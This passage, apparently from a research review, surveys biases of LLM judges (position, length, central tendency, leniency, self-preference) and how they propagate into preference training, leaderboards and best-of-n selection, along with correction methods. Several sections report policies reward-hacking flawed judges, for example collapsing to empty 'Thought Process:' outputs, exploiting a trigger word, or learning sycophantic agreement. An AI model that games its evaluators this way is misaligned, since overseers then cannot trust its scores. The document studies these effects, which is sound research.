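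Researchers also have to choose how to count ties. One method in the *WARP* study had 66 wins, 28 losses and 62 ties after a majority vote among the five judges. Its win rate is 70% if ties are left out, 62% if each counts as half a win, and 42% if each counts as a loss.

### What a single verdict leaves out

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 52% chance of being better in one pair and a 95% chance in another. The judge labels both pairs "A". If the probabilities are calibrated, 48 in 100 labels of the first kind are wrong and 5 in 100 of the second, but the labels look the same in a dataset that stores only the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first probability corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08 and the second to 2.94.

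Reducing probabilities to verdicts can also create ties. If A has a 90% chance of winning when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the two verdicts conflict and many researchers would record a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives 65% in favour of A.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and included a tie option in the prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they combined the two finished verdicts, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first and then took the most likely verdict.

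They found a similar loss when judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. Suppose a judge gives both answers a 60% chance of a 7, with the remaining 40% on an 8 for one and a 6 for the other. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the average scores are 7.4 and 6.6. Across four judges and several formats, the average was more accurate than the most likely output in 92 of 120 comparisons.

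When a judge scores each answer separately, using its average score instead of its most likely score improves accuracy mostly by breaking ties. On RewardBench, the most likely scores were equal in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the average scores favored the right answer 72% and 69% of the time. A tie earns half a point, so breaking these ties should raise accuracy by about 3.7 and 6.7 percentage points, close to the actual gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

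Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict, narrows the distribution of its judgments. When GPT-4o scored responses separately on RewardBench, chain-of-thought reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning, so its final probabilities no longer reflect others it might have taken. When the researchers used the average of the judge's score distribution, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons.

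Smaller judges, however, needed the reasoning to choose directly between two answers. Prometheus-2-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it. The prompts asked only for a brief explanation, so these results may not apply to newer models that reason at length.

### When should a judge abstain?

A judge's probabilities can also determine when it should abstain. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1957 rule of abstaining when no option is probable enough. The threshold depends on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with abstaining, and the same comparison determines when an answer should hedge. With a threshold of 0.8, a judge would give a verdict on a pair if its preferred option had a probability of 0.95, but abstain if the probability were 0.52.

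*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses two measures to describe a judge that can abstain: its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. Suppose a judge would be right on 80 of 100 pairs if it had to decide them all. It declines 20 and is right on 68 of the other 80, so its error rate falls from 20% to 15%. It would have been right on only 12 of the 20 it declined, so those pairs were harder for it than the rest. If its error rate on the decided pairs had stayed at 20%, abstaining would have reduced its coverage without making its verdicts more accurate.

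A probability threshold for abstaining misses cases where a judge is quite sure that the evidence conflicts and should therefore favor neither side. *Cherry-pick Override* separates these cases from ordinary uncertainty and reports that judges use both kinds of non-committal verdict less than their instructions allow. Earlier research cited in the fact-checking study similarly found that strong models abstain poorly on unanswerable questions, that their stated confidence is unreliable, and that they are overconfident in their own answers.

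### Scores that bunch together

Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in models' scores on the clock drawing test, which screens for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 597 drawings, about 100 for each human reference score.

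All the models gave fewer extreme scores than the human raters. GPT-5 was the most accurate, but of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, it gave 57 a 1, and of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a 4. Overall, 92% of its scores were within one point of the reference, a measure that hides this pattern. The researchers also tested GPT-5 with one prompt that added 30 scored examples and another that removed all clinical terms in case they made the model cautious.

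| Prompt | Average error | Agreement on drawings scored 0 | Agreement on drawings scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped, mostly at the top of the scale, while removing clinical terms made the scores worse.

When a drawing belongs at the end of a scale, any scoring error must fall towards the middle, so such errors don't prove a reluctance to use extreme scores. A rater who is unsure whether a drawing deserves a 3, 4 or 5 may reasonably choose 4. The drawings that did receive an extreme score are more informative. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5 and to 26 of those they had scored 4. This suggests it could not tell the two groups apart, and using 5 more often would not have fixed that. At the bottom of the scale, it gave a 0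 to about 34 of the drawings that people had scored 0 and to only 2 of those they had scored 1. Its zeros were nearly always right, so it could have given more of them. Reluctance is a better explanation there, and it would also fit the small effect of the examples.

The paper's statistical comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-5 made more errors overall than the other model, an image model trained on this task. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the image model, but the reported error measures imply that about 60% of each model's errors were towards the middle.

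Scores can also bunch around a particular number. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small Llama and Qwen models rate the coherence of 1,600 news summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The numbering changed how well the scores matched human ratings, although it should not matter. On the 2–6 scale, Llama models favoured 4, the midpoint, while smaller Qwen models favoured 2, the lowest score. The Qwen models also leaned towards 2 on the 0–4 scale, where it is the midpoint, so a test on that scale alone would have looked like central tendency, a preference for middle scores. But Fujinuma recorded unreadable outputs as the lowest score, which may have added to the 2s on the 2–6 scale.

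Contrastive decoding tries to cancel such a preference with a smaller model from the same family. It chooses the score with the highest value of

log p_main − λ log p_assistant

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the main model gives a 4 a probability of 0.45 and a 3 a probability of 0.35, while the assistant gives them 0.70 and 0.20. With λ = 0.5, the values are −0.62 for a 4 and −0.25 for a 3, so the method chooses 3. The assistant's strong preference for 4 counts as a sign of shared bias.

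The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking. The assistants are a 1B Llama and a 3B Qwen model.

| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | With contrastive decoding | Qwen 2.5 14B | With contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
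| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The average gain is 11.7% for Qwen and 9% for Llama, although the paper's text gives 6.7% for Llama. Most of the gain comes from scales on which the judge had done badly. Llama's best result uses the 3–7 scale without correction, and Qwen needs almost no correction on the 1–5 scale. Choosing a good scale would therefore work about as well as correction for these judges. Both approaches need some human ratings, to compare the scales or to set λ.

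### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Some LLM judges give a high score rather than a middle one when they are uncertain. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave a score of 5 to more than half of the answers it rated.

*Judging the Judges* (2024), which shares its main title with Shi and colleagues' paper on position bias, estimates this leniency for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P_+. For Llama 2 70B, P_c is estimated at 0.66 and P_+ at 0.99, so it would accept about 34% of wrong answers and reject almost no right ones. Most of the judges had a P_+ well above 0.5, but JudgeLM-7B, which was fine-tuned for judging, was strict, with a P_+ of 0.19.

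Leniency persists in newer judges. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges, all but GPT-5.4, gave higher scores than human experts. Grok 4.3's scores typically differed from the experts' by 13 points, even though they were only 2 points too high on average.

### Does RLHF produce these habits?

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues suggest that human annotators avoid extreme ratings and that RLHF passes this aversion on to models. They did not test the idea, and it is doubtful because RLHF usually trains on pairwise labels, which record which answer won and contain no middle score for a model to copy. Overconfidence after RLHF should also make verdicts firmer, which is more consistent with judges declaring few ties than with their ratings clustering near the middle of the scale.

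The closest comparison of models before and after RLHF is again the survey experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues. When they removed the middle option from a question, most RLHF-trained models shifted towards the mild options more than base models did. This hints at a stronger tendency to choose moderate answers, but the result has the same limits as their test of option order.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base models with chat models as judges, using models of up to 12 billion parameters. The base models could not reliably score real texts above scrambled ones, so the comparison mostly showed that post-training had made the models usable as judges. None of the studies of ties, middle scores or leniency compares an instruction-tuned judge with the same model after RLHF, so the cause of these tendencies remains unknown.

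## What happens when biased judgments train or rank other models?

A judge's biases matter most when people use its verdicts to train or rank other models. The damage depends more on whether the judge's mistakes consistently favour the same kind of answer than on how often it is wrong.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Suppose answer A deserves to win 70% of its comparisons with answer B, but chance flips a share e of the labels. The share of labels in favour of A is then

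0.7(1 − e) + 0.3e

If A truly beats B in 70% of comparisons and a judge flips each result at random with probability e = 0.1, A's recorded win rate is 66%. A's lead over B shrinks from 40 points to 32, which is 80% of its true size. In general, random flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2e. *ROPO* (2024) proves that they also multiply the distance between the best-fitting DPO model's preference probabilities and one half by this factor.

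A stays ahead as long as e is below one half, so extra labels can make up for the noise. Detecting a lead that is 80% as large takes about 1.6 times as many labels (1/0.8²). *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives a compatible bound for a version of DPO that corrects for noise. In that bound, random flips multiply the method's error by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2e), which is 1.25 for 10% flips and 5 for 40%.

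Position bias produces noise of this kind if the order of the answers is random. Judge X from the earlier example picks the same answer in both orders on 62 of 100 pairs, the first slot both times on 30, and the second slot both times on 8. If X sees each pair once, in random order, its labels on the 38 unstable pairs are random. Assuming one answer in each pair is better, about 19 of those labels will be wrong, so e is 0.19 and the average lead shrinks to 62% of its original size, equal to X's position consistency.

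However, this noise falls entirely on the unstable pairs, whose labels lose all their information. Since order matters most when two answers are close in quality, the labels preserve only the clear distinctions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a similar pattern in preference data generally, with more disagreement on ambiguous prompts. It estimates that 6.09% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an LLM, are noisy.

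When answers are shown in a fixed order, the same bias favors one system. Suppose two equally good systems, P and Q, each win 31 of X's 62 stable pairs. If P's answers always come first, P also wins the 30 pairs on which X picks the first slot twice, for a total of 61 out of 100. If they always come second, P wins 39. With a random order, it wins 50 on average. Collecting more pairs in a fixed order makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

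A reward model can learn a judge's style bias even when the order of the answers is random, because the style moves with the answer. Suppose a judge picks the more confident of two equally good answers 60% of the time, whichever comes first. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for confidence. With 100 labels, the 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the bias is barely distinguishable from chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and the reward model learns the bias reliably.

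*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the reward from an AI judge as R* + δ, where R* is the true reward and δ is a bias such as a preference for length or confidence. Training raises the sum, whether the gain comes from R* or δ. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias" and reports that people often describe human feedback as high-noise and low-bias. However, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators' state can also bias human labels, shifting choices in a consistent direction. Even a shift from 50% to 53% in how often annotators choose one kind of answer, a reward difference of 0.12, gives that kind a steady advantage if it recurs across a class of prompts.

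### Experiments with planted errors

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, added either random or systematic errors to the same human preference data and trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on it with DPO. They measured how often the trained model's implied reward favoured the answer people had preferred. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered this rate by 1.0 percentage point. Flipping 10% according to length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers, lowered it by 11.6 points.

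An example shows why the second figure is so much larger. If the longer answer wins 60 of 100 pairs, flipping 10% of the labels at random reduces this to 58 on average. Flipping ten labels that all favour the longer answer reduces it to 50. The model also applies what it learns about length to pairs with unflipped labels. But a bias towards longer answers might have done less harm on this measure, because longer answers often win in human data too.

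Random errors still do some harm. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a DPO model trained with 10% of labels randomly flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on the original labels, where 50% would mean they were equally good. A model trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. Reward models seem less sensitive to random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones gave a RewardBench score of 0.804, close to the score without noise, and replacing half gave 0.757. A random label is correct about half the time, so replacing half the labels is roughly equivalent to flipping 25% of them.

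Reinforcement learning makes the contrast sharper because the policy can learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with automatic checkers, some of them LLM judges. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed.

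In another study, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A similar trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop. The effect depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. Chat models already produce lists, flattery and confident statements, so if a judge rewards these, training can reinforce them without much exploration.

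LLM judges also have weaknesses of this sort that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted as correct empty phrases that sound like the start of an argument. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. These judges decided whether an answer was correct, not which of two was better, but the policies learned what the judges rewarded in the same way.

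### One round of AI feedback

Researchers worry about a feedback loop in which an RLHF-trained judge labels answers, a new model learns from the labels, and that model later becomes a judge. There is direct evidence that a new model can learn a judge's preferences this way.

The clearest experiment concerns agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write two grading rubrics for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rubric emphasised the value and the other emphasised its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An LLM judge scored the answers by one of the rubrics.

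After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each model on about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement. They counted agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, models trained with the opposite rubrics in 36.9%, and a model trained with a neutral judge in 37.9%. For all 20 values, the emphasised rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The overall difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when training stopped.

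This demonstrates amplification during training, but the bias came from the rubrics. One of them rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had also selected values that were likely to make a judge favour agreement, while 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The comparison between rubrics therefore doesn't measure how much flattery a judge passes on without being told to reward it. The preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in LLM judges could be passed on in this way, but they did not train a policy with those judges. According to the formal condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training increases agreement, to a first approximation, when answers that endorse the user's belief earn more reward on average than answers that don't.

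The effect of training on stated confidence depends on the reward model. In the control run of Leng and colleagues, a reward model that preferred high confidence scores apparently taught the policy to state the highest score almost every time. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and both stated confidence and accuracy on trivia questions stayed at the level of the untrained model. This reward model had little bias towards confidence to pass on, since only 6.3% of its correct verdicts reversed in the test of confident tone by Zhou, Huang and colleagues.

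When Lamparth and colleagues applied their strongest length penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which would make sense because a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" adds tokens. A reward can therefore increase stated confidence without favouring it directly.

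Longer summaries are harder to attribute to AI feedback. Lee and colleagues trained some policies on AI labels and others on human labels, and both kinds wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned baseline.

Their experiments support the idea that position bias mostly acts as noise. The extra-small PaLM 2 labeller had a far stronger position bias than the large one. Yet people preferred summaries from a policy trained on the extra-small model's labels to the baseline's summaries 68% of the time, compared with 71% for a policy trained on the large model's labels. Averaging the labels over both orders would have cancelled any preference based only on position. The small loss is still surprising because the extra-small labeller was presumably also worse at judging quality.

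### Does the bias grow from round to round?

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that flaws in AI judges could grow over successive training cycles. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) names position bias and self-preference as weaknesses of AI feedback. These are arguments rather than experimental results, and the experiments described above all stop after one round.

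A feedback loop forms only if a judge's preferences change how the new model writes, and that change then affects the new model's own preferences when it acts as a judge. The experiments support the first link. The evidence for the second is indirect. Judges tend to favour text that is more predictable to them, and training makes a rewarded style more predictable to the model.

Even with both links, the bias may fade. Suppose a judge gives confident answers a bonus of 0.4. If each new judge's bonus is 80% of its predecessor's, the bonus falls to 0.13 after five rounds. If the figure is 120%, the bonus grows to 1.0. None of these studies measured this percentage. Measuring it would require testing each new model as a judge, on pairs that differ only in style, before it labels data for the next one.

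Position bias is less likely to spread through such a loop, because the new model usually learns from one answer at a time.

### Rubric order and the top-ranked answer

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't favor an answer for its position, but its prompt may still list the possible scores in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested judges whose prompts described what each score from 1 to 5 means. They presented the descriptions in ten orders, five rotating the usual list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five rotating the reversed list. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored the order would pick the score in each position 20% of the time.

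The researchers then ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, once by average score over the ten orders and once by average score over ten repeated judgments in the usual order. The table shows how often the judges picked the first and last positions on SummEval, and how often the top-ranked candidate differed between the two rankings. Vicuna-Bench is a set of 80 chat questions.

| Judge | Picks first position | Picks last position | Top changes, MT-Bench | Top changes, Vicuna-Bench | Top changes, SummEval |
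|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 21.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 18.8% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 33.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B has almost no position preference on average, but its top candidate changes on 21–38% of prompts. Gemma-3-27B has the strongest position preference on SummEval, yet its top candidate changes less often than GPT-OSS-120B's on all three datasets.

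Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose two answers would score 4.1 and 3.9 on average over all orders, and that using only the standard order independently moves each score up or down by 0.3 with equal probability. The average shift is zero, but one time in four, the better answer drops to 3.8 while the other rises to 4.2, and the ranking reverses. With four candidates, more close pairs can change places. Xu and colleagues also explain that reversals depend on how much the effect varies between items.

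Ties probably account for some of the changes. At temperature 0, repeating a judgment in the same order nearly always gives the same whole number, so several candidates will often share the top score. Averages over ten orders are rarely equal. If two candidates both score 4 in the standard order but average 3.8 and 4.1 over the ten, the top candidate may change only because the average breaks the tie. The paper does not explain how it ranks tied candidates, so the share of real reversals could be well below the reported figures.

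The order in which a prompt lists scoring criteria, such as coherence and relevance, also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. For Qwen3.5-9B, it changed one criterion's average score by 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

Xu and colleagues conclude that training a reward model on such scores would mean training it on a different winner for about a quarter of prompts, but they did not train a reward model. If the rubric's order were randomized for each judgment, the errors would partly cancel. Developers who use the same rubric for a whole dataset repeat the same order, so judging an answer again would reproduce its error.

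### Leaderboards and best-of-n selection

A leaderboard averages over many prompts, so it can rank systems correctly even if many individual verdicts are wrong. If random errors flip 10% of verdicts, a system that should win 55% of its comparisons wins 54%. It stays ahead, but confirming its lead takes more prompts.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports both position and length effects in a ranking of five models. An answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position in the prompt, compared with 20% if there were no bias. The researchers randomised the order for every judgment, so no model benefited consistently. The longer answer also won 53.7% of the pairwise comparisons implied by the rankings. If some of that preference is a bias, randomising the order does not remove it, and a model that usually writes longer answers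 keeps its advantage across prompts. Habitual hedging can lower a model's win rate much more, as GPT-4o's steep fall with added weakeners showed.

Best-of-n selection uses a judge on a smaller scale. A model writes n answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the candidates are equally good and the judge's errors are random, it picks one at random, which wastes computation but does no other harm. A style bias instead changes what users see, without any training. If a model writes a list in 10% of its answers and the judge always prefers a list among equally good answers, the share of lists among the selected answers is

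1 − 0.9^n

This is 34% for n = 4 and 81% for n = 16. The effect would be smaller with a real judge, because its preference is weaker and the candidates differ in quality. Drawing more candidates still makes it more likely that at least one has the style the judge favours.

### A judge from the same family

Self-preference can distort a leaderboard even if the answer order is random and the judge sees no model names. Suppose two developers compare their two equally good systems, each using a judge from its own model family. With the average family bias of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found, each could conclude that its own system wins about 57% of the time. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this bias as particularly worrying because it can directly undermine an evaluation's validity.

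How a biased reward model affects training depends on where the candidate answers come from. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model favours the style of the policy's base model. In a dataset that mixes answers from several model families, this preference changes which answers win. But in best-of-n selection or GRPO, all candidates for a prompt usually come from one model, so a bonus they all share raises every score equally and doesn't affect how they compare. The reward model still favours the candidates most typical of the family, which could make the answers less varied.

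AI feedback can be useful even when the judge and the policy come from the same model family. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same PaLM 2 checkpoint served as the judge and as the starting point for the policy. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's in 66% of comparisons. The human evaluation makes this result convincing, because the checkpoint might have favored the trained policy's answers for matching the checkpoint's own preferences.

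## Which corrections work, and what do they leave uncorrected?

Researchers can correct a judge's bias through its prompt, during its training, or after it gives its verdicts. Position bias is the easiest to correct because nobody disputes that the order of the answers is irrelevant. Correcting style bias first requires someone to decide how often a longer or more confident answer should win.

### Judging in both orders

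The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. An answer scores 1 if it wins both times, 0 if it loses both times, and 0.5, a tie, if the verdict changes. Each answer appears once in each slot, so no system gains from its position on average, whichever slot the judge prefers.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and loses some information. Judge X from the earlier example needs 200 calls to produce 62 clear verdicts and 38 ties. Averaging probabilities instead of final verdicts keeps some of the information lost in ties. Scoring answers one at a time avoids order bias, but the judge then favours certain scores, which contrastive decoding only partly corrects.

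For a leaderboard, judging each pair once in random order also removes the average advantage of a slot, and can be a better use of the same budget. Suppose two systems are evenly matched and Judge X has a budget of 200 calls. If it judges 100 pairs in both orders, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. If it judges 200 different pairs once, the standard error is 3.5 points. Ignoring random variation between runs, using both orders is more precise only when position consistency is below 50%. Using both orders makes more sense when pairs are scarce or when the labels will train another model, because you can't tell from a single verdict whether it depends on the order.

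Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders when they measured how much judges favour their own model family. For the Gemma judge, the winner changed with the order in 78.8% of pairs. Random noise that doesn't depend on the order can't explain this rate, because it would make the two verdicts disagree at most half the time. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q would pick different winners in the two orders with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 78.8% when q is about 0.88.

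The resulting ties pulled the measured family preference towards zero. It averaged 6.7 points over all pairs and 21.1 points over the pairs with consistent verdicts. The ties explain only part of this difference. Consistent pairs made up 44.6% of the total, so if ties were the only cause, the preference among consistent pairs would be about 15 points (6.7 / 0.446). The rest probably comes from selection, since the Qwen judge contributed many more consistent pairs than the Gemma judge. Awuni and colleagues therefore treat 21.1 as a sensitivity check, not a corrected estimate.

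The dilution comes from position bias, which had already hidden whatever preference the judges had on the unstable pairs, rather than from averaging. If the judges had seen each pair once, in random order, those pairs would have favoured each family about half the time and still added nothing to the average.

Swapping also does nothing about style: a judge that always picks the longer answer has a position consistency of 100%.

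### Estimating the verdict at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects its win rates for length with a regression. In simplified form, the regression is

log-odds that the model wins = θ + φ · d

where θ is the model's advantage at equal length, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and φ is the strength of the judge's response to length. After fitting θ and φ to the verdicts, the researchers set d to zero and calculate the win rate that remains.

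Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are typically one unit longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5. Correcting to equal length lowers the log-odds of winning from 0.41 to −0.09, a win rate of about 48%. The data can separate θ from φ only if the length difference varies between prompts. If the model's answers were always one unit longer, the verdicts would determine only θ + φ.

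The correction can reverse a conclusion. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compare several ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Further training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's answers | 36.1% | 33.3% |
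| DPO with a Skywork reward model | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Repeated DPO with the judge Rubric-ARM | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with OnlineRubrics | 55.0% | 30.4% |

OnlineRubrics, a method that generates scoring criteria during training, has the highest raw win rate in the table and the lowest corrected win rate. Repeated DPO with Rubric-ARM raises the raw win rate by 18.5 points and the corrected rate by 7.8, so the correction removes more than half of the apparent gain. Some of the figures come from earlier papers, so small differences between rows may reflect different test conditions.

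Setting d to zero treats the entire effect of length as bias. That overcorrects if readers value some of the extra text, as they seemed to in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. To match human preferences, one could estimate φ separately for people and for the judge, and remove only the difference. Even then, the correction can't separate useful detail from padding, because it measures length only in characters.

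The regression also leaves other style preferences uncorrected. It could include terms for lists or weakeners, but someone would have to decide how much of each effect is legitimate. Correcting a leaderboard is also easier to justify than correcting a training reward. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, the model became more confident and less accurate.

### Separating order from preference, and judges from people

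Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate each judge's position bias instead of averaging it out, then adjust the judges' shared ranking to a limited number of human comparisons. For a given judge, each system i has a score s_i, and the judge has an order effect b. The log-odds that system i beats system j are:

s_i − s_j + b when i comes first

s_i − s_j − b when i comes second

This resembles the model in *BayesJudge*, but here each system has one score across many prompts. That makes it possible to estimate b even if no pair appears in both orders. If system P appears before Q, Q before R, and R before P, the judge's three log-odds are s_P − s_Q + b, s_Q − s_R + b and s_R − s_P + b. Adding them cancels the scores and leaves 3b.

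Some common designs make it impossible to separate position bias from quality. If new systems always come first and older ones second, a preference for the first slot looks the same as higher quality in the new systems, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help. Cai and colleagues give a condition that can be checked before a design is used. The systems must be connected by comparisons, and at least one closed chain of comparisons must leave a nonzero multiple of the position-bias term b when the scores cancel.

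They also show that averaging over both orders generally distorts the scale of the scores. Suppose b is 2, P is better than Q by 1, and Q is better than R by 1. Averaging the probabilities gives P a 61% chance of beating Q and a 74% chance of beating R, which correspond to gaps of 0.45 and 1.05 instead of 1 and 2. The better system still comes out ahead, but by too little. The gap between Q and R is also 0.45, and the two smaller gaps add up to 0.90 rather than 1.05, so no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

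DIAL next combines the corrected scores of all judges into a consensus and compares it with human choices. The simplest version assumes that human scores equal the consensus multiplied by a constant, so for 20 systems it estimates one number from human data instead of 19. With 1,000 human comparisons, using human data alone gives an expected excess log loss of about 0.0095 in predicting human choices. Using the consensus gives 0.0005 plus any error from the consensus being wrong, so it helps if that error is below 0.009. With 10,000 comparisons, the error would have to be below 0.0009.

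A single constant can stretch the consensus ranking but cannot reorder it, except by turning it upside down. If every judge over-rewards length, this version retains the mistake however many human labels it receives. The adaptive version of DIAL lets human data change the consensus itself by minimising

human loss + λ · LLM loss

where each loss measures how badly the scores predict the comparisons. A small λ gives more weight to people, and a large one gives more weight to the judges. Cai and colleagues choose λ by estimating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

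The researchers tested DIAL on more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another collection of human comparisons. In one experiment, they used five judges with strong position bias and showed only 5% of the pairs in reverse order. A method that pooled the verdicts but ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL remained stable. DIAL also remained stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges whose verdicts depended only on position.

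With all 21 judges, DIAL's rankings agreed well with a separate human ranking of 20 systems on Chatbot Arena, even with few human labels. Rankings based on human comparisons alone could not be computed reliably with fewer than 800 comparisons. Above that number, the benefit over human data alone was modest. A competing method that also used the order-corrected consensus raised Kendall's τ (the share of pairs of systems ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly) by 0.017 to 0.056, equivalent to ranking roughly two to five more of the 190 pairs correctly. The adaptive version of DIAL was within 0.013 of this method, so most of the benefit seems to come from the consensus rather than from DIAL's way of calibrating it.

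When the researchers limited the LLM data to 2,000 judgments, adding human labels improved the adaptive version but hardly improved the single-constant version, as expected if the labels cannot change its ranking.

DIAL assumes that each judge has one order effect, but position bias can vary with the task and the scoring criterion. One could fit b separately for each task, but this would require more data. Cai and colleagues leave richer models of position and ties to future work. DIAL estimates the overall strength of systems, so it doesn't directly provide a corrected label for an individual pair of answers.

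### Training a judge to be consistent

Developers can instead train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards a judge for being right in both orders. The next table compares this reward with one given for each correct verdict, on pairs where the judge cannot tell which answer is better.

| What the judge does | Average reward per verdict | Reward for being right in both orders |
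|---|---|---|
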